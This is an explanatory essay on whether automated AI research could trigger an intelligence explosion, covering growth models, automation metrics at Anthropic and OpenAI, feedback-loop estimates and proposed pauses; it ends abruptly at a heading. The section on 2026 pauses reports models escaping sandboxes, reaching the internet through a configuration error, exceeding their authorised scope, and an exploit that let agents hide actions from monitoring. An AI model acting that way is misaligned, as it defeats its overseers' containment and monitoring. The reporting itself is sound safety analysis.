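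Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement rather than measurement, that each loop could sustain acceleration alone: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. The loops that seem most likely to keep going are also the slowest, because better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues note. Construction can also meet local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

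If a shortage of computing power held back software progress soon after AI reached human level, AI might stay near that level for several years while companies built the factories and data centres it needed to improve further.

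## How long each round of improvement takes, and where growth would level off

The growth equation treats self-improvement as continuous, as if every gain in software went straight back into research, but real AI improves in steps. A company has to train a model, test it and put it to work before the improvement can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time, and argues that it matters more than the size of each improvement in determining whether growth could go to infinity.

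### Four kinds of growth

Let A be an AI's ability on some scale. The shape of its growth depends on how the speed of improvement, dA/dt, changes as A rises. The four kinds of growth in the table start at the same level and speed, and the numbers are multiples of that level.

| Growth | Speed of improvement | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | constant | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
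| Exponential | proportional to A | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| Double-exponential | proportional to A × log A | 1.9 | 5.6 | 595 | 194 million |
| Hyperbolic | proportional to A² | 2 | infinite | – | – |

Growth in the hyperbolic row reaches a singularity in finite time. The first doubling takes six months, the next three months, and the next six weeks, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year. The growth equation gives this kind of growth whenever r is above 1.

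Double-exponential growth also overtakes every exponential eventually, but it never reaches infinity. Its growth rate, dA/dt divided by A, is log A, which rises without limit and so eventually passes the fixed rate of any exponential. A stays finite because log A grows at a speed equal to log A, which makes it an ordinary exponential, and an exponential is finite on every date. With the table's constants, A squares about every eight months, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

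Ord suggests that such growth might come about if A is the number of AI researchers and each one gets slightly more done, in proportion to the logarithm of A, when there are more of them to learn from. He admits that this is a narrow case, since small changes to the equation would produce either slower growth or a singularity.

Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. This is easy to miss because in economists' usual equations, all faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Davidson and colleagues, for example, call any faster-than-exponential growth "explosive." Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but remain finite on every future date.

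### Ten rounds of improvement

Suppose each round of improvement takes three months. Ten rounds then take 30 months. If instead the first round takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 × (1 − 1/2^10) ≈ 5.99 months

The tenth round would take about four hours and the twentieth about 15 seconds. All the rounds after the tenth, however many there are, would fit into the few hours left before the six months are up.

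If every round takes the same amount of time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite even if every round multiplies it a millionfold. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many finish within six months, and A goes to infinity even if each round adds the same small amount. A finite-time singularity therefore requires the generation time to approach zero.

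For a singularity to occur, the time each round takes also has to approach zero fast enough. If the rounds took 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on, the first ten would take under nine months, but the total time would grow without limit as the rounds continued, so there would be no singularity. Ord proves that a singularity occurs only if both the rounds take a finite total time and the improvements add up to an infinite total.

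The idea of ever-shorter rounds predates Chalmers. Ord traces it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs working as researchers, designing faster computers and then running on them, so that each doubling of speed took half as long as the last. Ord finds the model instructive but impractical, because each generation of chips has needed more labour and money than the one before, and factories can't produce new chips arbitrarily fast.

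He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times close to zero. But a minimum generation time might not keep AI near human level for long. If no round in the halving example could take less than a week, the first ten rounds would still finish in about seven months. If each round doubled the AI's ability, it would then double every week. This growth would be exponential, with no singularity, but the difference would matter little to people living through it. Ord similarly points out that if AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it again, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

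### What a round consists of now

Training is usually the longest part of a round. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more. Developers first run experiments to decide how to train the model, and after training they test and deploy it. Deployment need not add much time, because a developer can use a new model in its own research almost immediately. Burtsev assumes that an improvement takes half a year to affect later research, a figure he considers plausible but did not measure.

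In Burtsev's model, this delay limits how much extra research effort can help. Suppose feedback is strong enough that each gain in ability leads to a gain twice as large one round later. More researchers and chips would speed up the process, but the gains could never double faster than once per round, which means every six months unless rounds become shorter.

Small AI research projects can already spend most of their time waiting. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent several weeks designing a model. About 90 percent of that time went on training or waiting for a machine to become free, so the project would have gone only about 11 percent faster if the agent's thinking had taken no time. This was a single agent on a single problem, though, and its instructions let it run only one job at a time.

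A developer can shorten each round by improving the same model repeatedly instead of training a new one from scratch, because post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run, is much quicker. *Athanor* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents do post-training research. A training job takes hours, and the agents then have to wait for the evaluation. The system sends them each result as soon as it is ready, so they can plan the next step while other jobs are still running. This reduces idle time but doesn't make any single job faster.

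More efficient training could also shorten the main run. If training became twice as efficient, a company could build a model of the same quality in six weeks instead of three months. It could also keep training for three months and get a better model, but then the round would be no shorter. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either repeated post-training or more efficient training can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes like these would hold back progress.

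Ord notes that an AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. By contrast, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making method could take decades. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, since outsiders would otherwise have to guess.

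### What has to happen in sequence

Running more AI researchers side by side would also shorten a round, if they could divide the work. Trammell objects, as Ho and Whitfill do, that the growth equation lets any number of researchers work usefully at once. He imagines a robot factory whose productivity wouldn't double within ten minutes however many of today's engineers joined it, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, usually several times over. With a good enough simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and thinks the tools available at any moment limit how many researchers can be useful.

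He sees two reasons for the ceiling in AI research. One is that some of the calculations in training and experiments need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one finish sooner. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) makes a related argument about problems that are sequential by nature, such as working out step by step how some physical systems will develop. The sequential part of a task puts a hard limit on how much parallel work can speed it up.

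The other reason is that a million AI researchers have to coordinate, learning from each other's results and combining what they find. Copies of one model may be much easier to coordinate than people, and Trammell thinks this could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But he also suspects that a hundred Einsteins, all with the same biases, might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

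Whether the ceiling prevents an explosion depends on how fast it rises. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual results still hold. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology they are improving, Trammell's model still produces an explosion, but a slower one. If it rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation might make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, which would explain why economists could leave the ceiling out of their models.

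There is very little evidence on which of these cases applies. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that one AI agent ran 2.26 trials an hour, while ten specialised agents that shared their results ran 18.15, about 80 percent of a perfect tenfold gain. But ten agents could run ten times as many trials without learning ten times as much, and the result may not hold for a million agents. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, and recording the group size at which extra agents stop improving the result.

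### Why growth has to level off

No physical quantity can follow an accelerating curve forever. The growth equation has no upper limit, but Ord regards this as a by-product of its simple form, and the change needed to add one is small. For exponential growth, it is:

dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K)

K is the level at which growth stops, and k is the growth rate when A is far below K. The S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, is steepest when A is half of K, and then flattens. The same kind of correction works for growth that is faster than exponential.

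Ord sketches how an intelligence explosion might unfold if each round of improvement takes some minimum time and growth has a ceiling. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until it nears the ceiling and levels off.

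(Some scores can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. If an AI's average time between mistakes becomes infinite, it has simply stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this, so an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of work METR tests, and the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.)

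Early growth gives almost no information about the height of the ceiling. When the present level, A, is 1 percent of the ceiling, K, the growth rate is 99 percent of what it would be with no ceiling. When A is a millionth of K, it is 99.9999 percent. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these rates apart, so today's trends fit a plateau at a hundred times the present level about as well as one at a million times.

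### How high the plateau might be

Physics sets limits that no AI could pass. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and upper bounds on how fast matter can compute and how much information a region of space can hold. Mathematics also sets limits, because some problems have no general method of solution and others may need impractical amounts of computing. An AI would also have to act on incomplete measurements and wait for experiments that it couldn't simulate.

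These limits rule out an all-knowing AI, but they don't imply that growth would level off near human level. Human brains are subject to the same physical laws, and nothing in those laws suggests that brains are the best possible thinking machines. Genewein and colleagues say that, even given these limits, it isn't easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing.

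Practical limits could be much lower. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best use of the computing power it runs on. The available training data may lack information about some fields, especially knowledge that people can't put into words. Self-improvement could also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that began it.

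The best case for a plateau near human level comes from these practical ceilings. If AI can surpass people only where a computer can check the answers, then, as Ord says, even unlimited computing power might not make it better than humans in every field. It would level off far above people in mathematics and perhaps close to them in fields where success is hard to judge. Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI would stop near human level. They expect the stopping point to depend on how far effective computing power can grow and how much each increase helps.

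No evidence so far shows where growth would level off, so models of self-improvement have to assume a ceiling. In Burtsev's scenarios, stronger feedback cuts the time between human-level AI and superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months, but he assumed a ceiling above superintelligence. If he had set it just below, the AI would never have become superintelligent, however strong the feedback.

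Burtsev's ceiling also applies to one style of research, and a new kind of algorithm could raise it and set off another period of rapid growth. AI might therefore level off several times. Genewein and colleagues think today's methods could reach their natural limits by the end of this decade, or could continue until then without a major obstacle. If AI levelled off near human level, it might stay there for a few months or several decades before somebody found a better method.

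## What measurements of AI doing AI research show

AI companies have begun to publish figures on whether AI has started to speed up its own development, although nobody can measure in advance where AI progress would level off. The figures are easy to misread because AI's share of the research work, the productivity of the researchers who use it and the pace of AI progress are three different quantities. Most of the figures are about AI's share of the work, but an intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising.

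### How a large share can give a small speed-up

Suppose a research project takes a person 100 hours, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent choosing the question, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI writes 80 percent of the code in almost no time, that saves 32 hours, but the researcher spends 8 hours checking AI's code. The project then takes 76 hours, so the researcher is only about 1.3 times as fast.

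The effect on AI progress is smaller still, because AI also improves through greater computing power. If half of each year's progress comes from research and half from additional chips, making research 1.3 times as fast makes AI progress about 1.16 times as fast. This is also a one-time increase. For progress to keep accelerating, each better AI would have to raise the speed again.

Even if AI writes a large share of the code, it may not have saved anyone time. If people write as much code as before and AI adds four times as much, AI's share is 80 percent, whatever the extra code is worth. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, includes a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

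### What the companies report

Anthropic reports that AI writes over 80 percent of the code merged into its production codebase. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company also reports that lines merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. AI therefore appears to have mostly added to the code people write instead of replacing it. If an engineer merges eight times as much code and AI writes 80 percent of it, the other 20 percent is 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024.

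Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of how much more productive its engineers have become, as quoted in Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the constraint at the company, so writing code faster would achieve little until people could review it faster.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

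By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports a share of 1 percent in March, so nearly all of the rise came in the five months after that.

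The rise may look more sudden than the change in ability, because the scale has discrete levels. If Claude became slightly more reliable, staff might stop directing it closely on many tasks at about the same time, and that work would move from AL3 to AL4. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the index will be too high.

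OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

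The same report says that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure how long the agents ran and how much computing they used, not what they achieved, so they don't show that AI did three-quarters of the research.

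OpenAI's figures on agents' success rates are more useful. Between January and July, agents generally became more successful at tasks of several lengths. But among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. An AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded, and the results leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents failed more often on those tasks, the true success rates would be lower.

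Planning remains mostly human work. OpenAI reports that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. Each researcher was running more experiments than ever in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so AI doesn't account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures of activity have risen.

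### What outsiders have found

AI can produce promising research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which AI's ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with people's. AI has done less well on whole projects. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra drew lessons from four attempts at autonomous research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both AI's research taste and its execution. Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result fits OpenAI's finding that its agents still need a lot of human steering.

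Chan and colleagues cite a more favorable result, in which an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a major conference. They note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

AI has made clearer progress at repeating research that people have already done. In CORE-Bench, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But the test doesn't show whether AI could choose research questions and experiments well, because the original researchers had already made those choices.

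The evidence on how much AI helps researchers comes mainly from asking them. In the document Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues which found that AI made software engineers less productive. The 2025 study used older models, so it is weak evidence about the latest ones, but it shows that AI doesn't necessarily save time.

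Surveys can also understate what AI can do. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions weren't detailed enough.

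*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Almost all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release, so outsiders might be unable to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or rule one out.

### Why time horizons have become hard to read

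METR's time horizons are an independent measure of what AI can do alone. According to The Decoder, the horizon at a 50 percent success rate rose from about four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR said only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It estimates a model's horizon from how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the model still succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has little data on where the rate would reach 50 percent, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. That change is small by comparison, equal to about one month's growth at the recent pace.

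Forecasts based on the horizon depend heavily on which trend continues. Chan and colleagues report that it used to double about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If it was exactly 16 hours in the spring of 2026, then by mid-2028 the older trend would take it to about 230 hours, or six weeks of full-time work, and the newer trend to about 8,000 hours, or four years. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI will be able to automate months-long research projects by then, which falls between the two projections.

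Even a reliable time horizon wouldn't show how much AI speeds up research. A model that succeeds at a two-day task half the time may save a researcher two days, or it may make a mistake that takes three days to find.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

AI progress accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90 percent faster in April, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40 percent faster in October. AI coding agents probably didn't cause the change, because AI was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code in January 2025. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

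If the surge in automation since then had greatly accelerated progress, the index should have started to rise faster again. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year, which is close to the rate since 2024. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. It may be too early to see an effect, since better research takes time to produce a better model.

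Researchers also disagree about how much a given rise in productivity would speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through higher productivity would require a gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate and offers a guess that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough.

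If AI progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a fourfold gain in speed would make progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's. A 1.8-fold acceleration should soon be obvious on Epoch AI's index. If the index keeps rising at its present rate, either the fourfold gain isn't real or extra research labor matters less than Redwood thinks.

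### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues consider it necessary for an intelligence explosion from software alone.

The calculation uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms again. Multiplying the elasticities of these steps gives the strength of the loop. If the product is 0.8, a 10 percent improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 8 percent, then 6.4 percent, and so on, until the effect fades. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. The condition for self-sustaining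 acceleration is therefore:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research corresponds to r in the growth equation. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. To estimate how algorithms affect capability, they assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, then compare models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them. A tenfold rise in computing power is associated with a gain of about 15 points, which gives a value of 6.5 in the equation.

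There is almost no evidence for the remaining quantity, the effect of capability on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how large it would have to be:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

For AI progress to sustain itself, each additional ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. If algorithms become 10 percent more efficient, AI gains about 0.6 ECI points. At 15 percent per point, this makes research almost 10 percent more productive. With a return of 1, algorithms then improve by almost another 10 percent, which is just about enough to keep the loop going.

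Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as the Mythos survey suggests, their productivity rose by an average of about 9 percent per point. At the threshold of 15 percent per point, they would now be about nine times as productive. The 1.4-fold to twofold gains in METR's survey would mean an average rise of only 2 to 4 percent per point.

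Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough, and fairly small changes to its inputs can reverse the result. The return of 1 depends on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. They also list an estimate of tenfold yearly gains for the whole process of developing a model. If research effort still grew threefold, that estimate would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent estimate. But OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

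The 9 percent figure has its own problems because it combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8. It also measures how much AI helps people, who are only one input to research. If computing power for experiments hasn't grown as quickly, total research effort has risen by less than the survey suggests.

An average could also hide a recent increase. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points made researchers only 20 percent more productive and the other eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the later points would then have added about 16 percent, just above the threshold. Nobody has measured the gains this way, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gains per point are probably rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

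Even if the loop became strong enough, AI might improve rapidly only at the narrow abilities it needs for AI research. Its broader abilities would accelerate only if better algorithms kept improving them at a similar rate. Suppose the strength of the loop is 1.2, but every 1 percent gain in efficiency makes algorithms 0.3 percent less effective at improving broad abilities. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, algorithms would accelerate because 1.2 is above 1, but broad abilities would not, because 1.2 minus 0.3 is only 0.9.

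### How researchers read the evidence

Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automating AI research haven't reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" it. The 22 co-authors include well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. But they cite Cunningham and colleagues' analysis for this judgement, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence. Their argument that the gains will reach the threshold relies more on how fast AI is taking over research tasks, and the companies' figures support that part.

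The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches the opposite conclusion in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He argues that the feedback loop is far too weak, and sees no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. Marcus writes in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control, and that human-level AI will need new ideas, not just better-optimized code. The index from September covers more than coding, but Marcus's point about new ideas still holds, because neither company claims that AI sets its research direction.

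Naam and Chan and colleagues both think the loop is currently too weak for an explosion. They disagree mainly about how quickly that will change. The best way to settle this would be to measure how much each new model adds to research output, ideally by giving some teams the new model and others the old one. Companies could do this, but a large gain from one model wouldn't guarantee a large gain from the next.

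An interview study shows how much researchers' views depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had worked at one before, and nine were academics. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

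Twenty of the 25 interview participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

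Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong. Some participants noted that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and skeptics added that the companies have an incentive to exaggerate. All of these explanations could be true, so the company researchers' confidence is hard to use as evidence.

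The sample wasn't random, and Field and colleagues found ten of the participants through personal contacts or recommendations. A single author identified the themes, and Claude helped classify the participants' positions. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the automation that Anthropic and OpenAI now report. Participants said AI could then do software tasks lasting one or two hours, so some may have changed their minds since.

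### Two forecasts

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, gave a 60 percent chance that AI able to "autonomously build its own successor" would exist by the end of 2028. In a METR pilot study published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective computing power would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave a median of 8 percent. If effective computing power was growing tenfold a year, tripling its growth rate would mean a thousandfold increase every year.

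Clark sounds far more confident about an intelligence explosion than METR's forecasters, but he was predicting what AI will be able to do, while they were predicting how fast progress will be. AI could become able to build its own successor and still have to wait for experiments, training runs and new chips. Someone could therefore accept both forecasts and expect AI to match human researchers by the end of 2028 without progress becoming three times as fast by 2029. Clark also made his prediction nine months after theirs, when AI had taken over much more of the coding.

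## Whether people, or the AI itself, would stop at human level

Forecasts of AI progress usually assume that companies will keep trying to build better AI. But companies could decide to stop, and Chalmers thought such a choice was more likely than anything else to prevent an intelligence explosion. If AI did most of the research, it might also have its own reasons not to build a more capable successor.

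### What holding AI at one level would require

People who wanted to keep AI at human level would need a way to tell when it had reached it. Epoch AI's index doesn't mark that point, and AI's abilities are uneven, so a government would have to choose particular tests. AI could then keep improving at whatever the tests left out. Powerful models may also evade testing, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, which summarises the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

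On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A company would have to prove that it had reliable safeguards for each level before moving up to the next. The proposed measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower score. UA.News also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their models hard to compare. Perplexity could also miss real gains, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics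 without improving its text prediction.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. Ord mentions monthly speed limits, and enforced pauses when AI reaches certain levels. Any speed limit above zero would make the human-level stage longer but not permanent. If the best score on Epoch AI's index could rise by 8 points a year instead of the present 16, AI would take twice as long to get clearly beyond human level.

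Somebody would also have to check that developers kept to the limit. Chan and colleagues think companies could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing, because they use new AI internally first. They suggest closer oversight of data centres and ways to pause particular research workloads. Inspectors could probably find the largest data centres, but reaching a given level of AI takes less computing power every year. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient annually, matching the result of a training run that costs $1 billion now will cost about $4 million in five years, even if chips get no cheaper. Far more organisations could then break the limit, unless the agreement also stopped research on algorithms, which is much harder to detect than a large data centre.

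Each developer also has to believe that the others will hold back. In an ordinary arms race, every company does better by building more capable AI, whatever its rivals do. The law professor Peter Salib notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that AI development may instead be a stag hunt, a game with two stable outcomes, one where everybody builds and one where nobody does. Cooperation is somewhat easier in a stag hunt because no company gains by building if the others hold back, but a company that expects its rivals to build will still build.

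Antitrust law could also hinder a joint slowdown, because competitors who agree to one might be forming an illegal cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Amodei says governments may need to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. He also wants any agreement with an authoritarian government to address the risk of secret violations.

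### What developers stopped in 2026

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

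In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws, and on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The two groups had not verified OpenAI's fixes when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared.

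Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had already built the model, so shelving the release didn't stop the state of the art from advancing.

Anthropic chose a longer delay, putting off pre-training, the long main stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei says no incident prompted this. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, and it will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei admits will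 make up for some of the lost time. The delay was still in force in early December.

The delay is small compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. In November METR found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, a year at that pace would bring nearly 1.8 times as much progress as the previous year.

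Both companies paused to improve their safeguards and intend to continue once they think it is safe enough. Neither has decided to keep AI at a particular level of ability.

### Proposals to slow AI down or stop it

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September for slowing the improvement of AI models, but added that "progress will still seem fast". His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for a law that would let regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but leaves a qualified agency to set the thresholds and proposes no values for them, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out.

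He does propose a specific limit on self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Either would set a minimum generation time, which rules out a finite-time singularity. In the earlier example, where each round takes half as long as the one before, ten rounds finish within six months. They would take about ten months with a 14-day wait between rounds, and about 33 months with a 90-day wait. The real delay would be shorter, because the company could keep using its previous model for research during the wait.

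In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. If AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach the level that worries him, which he considers an optimistic assumption, a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days in total. He wants companies to stop altogether.

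The Statement on Superintelligence, an older proposal that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, comes closest to keeping AI at human level. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so the ban would still allow AI well past human level in most fields. OpenAI's proposed limit is also above human level, since it concerns how far beyond people AI may go.

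### What restraint would cost

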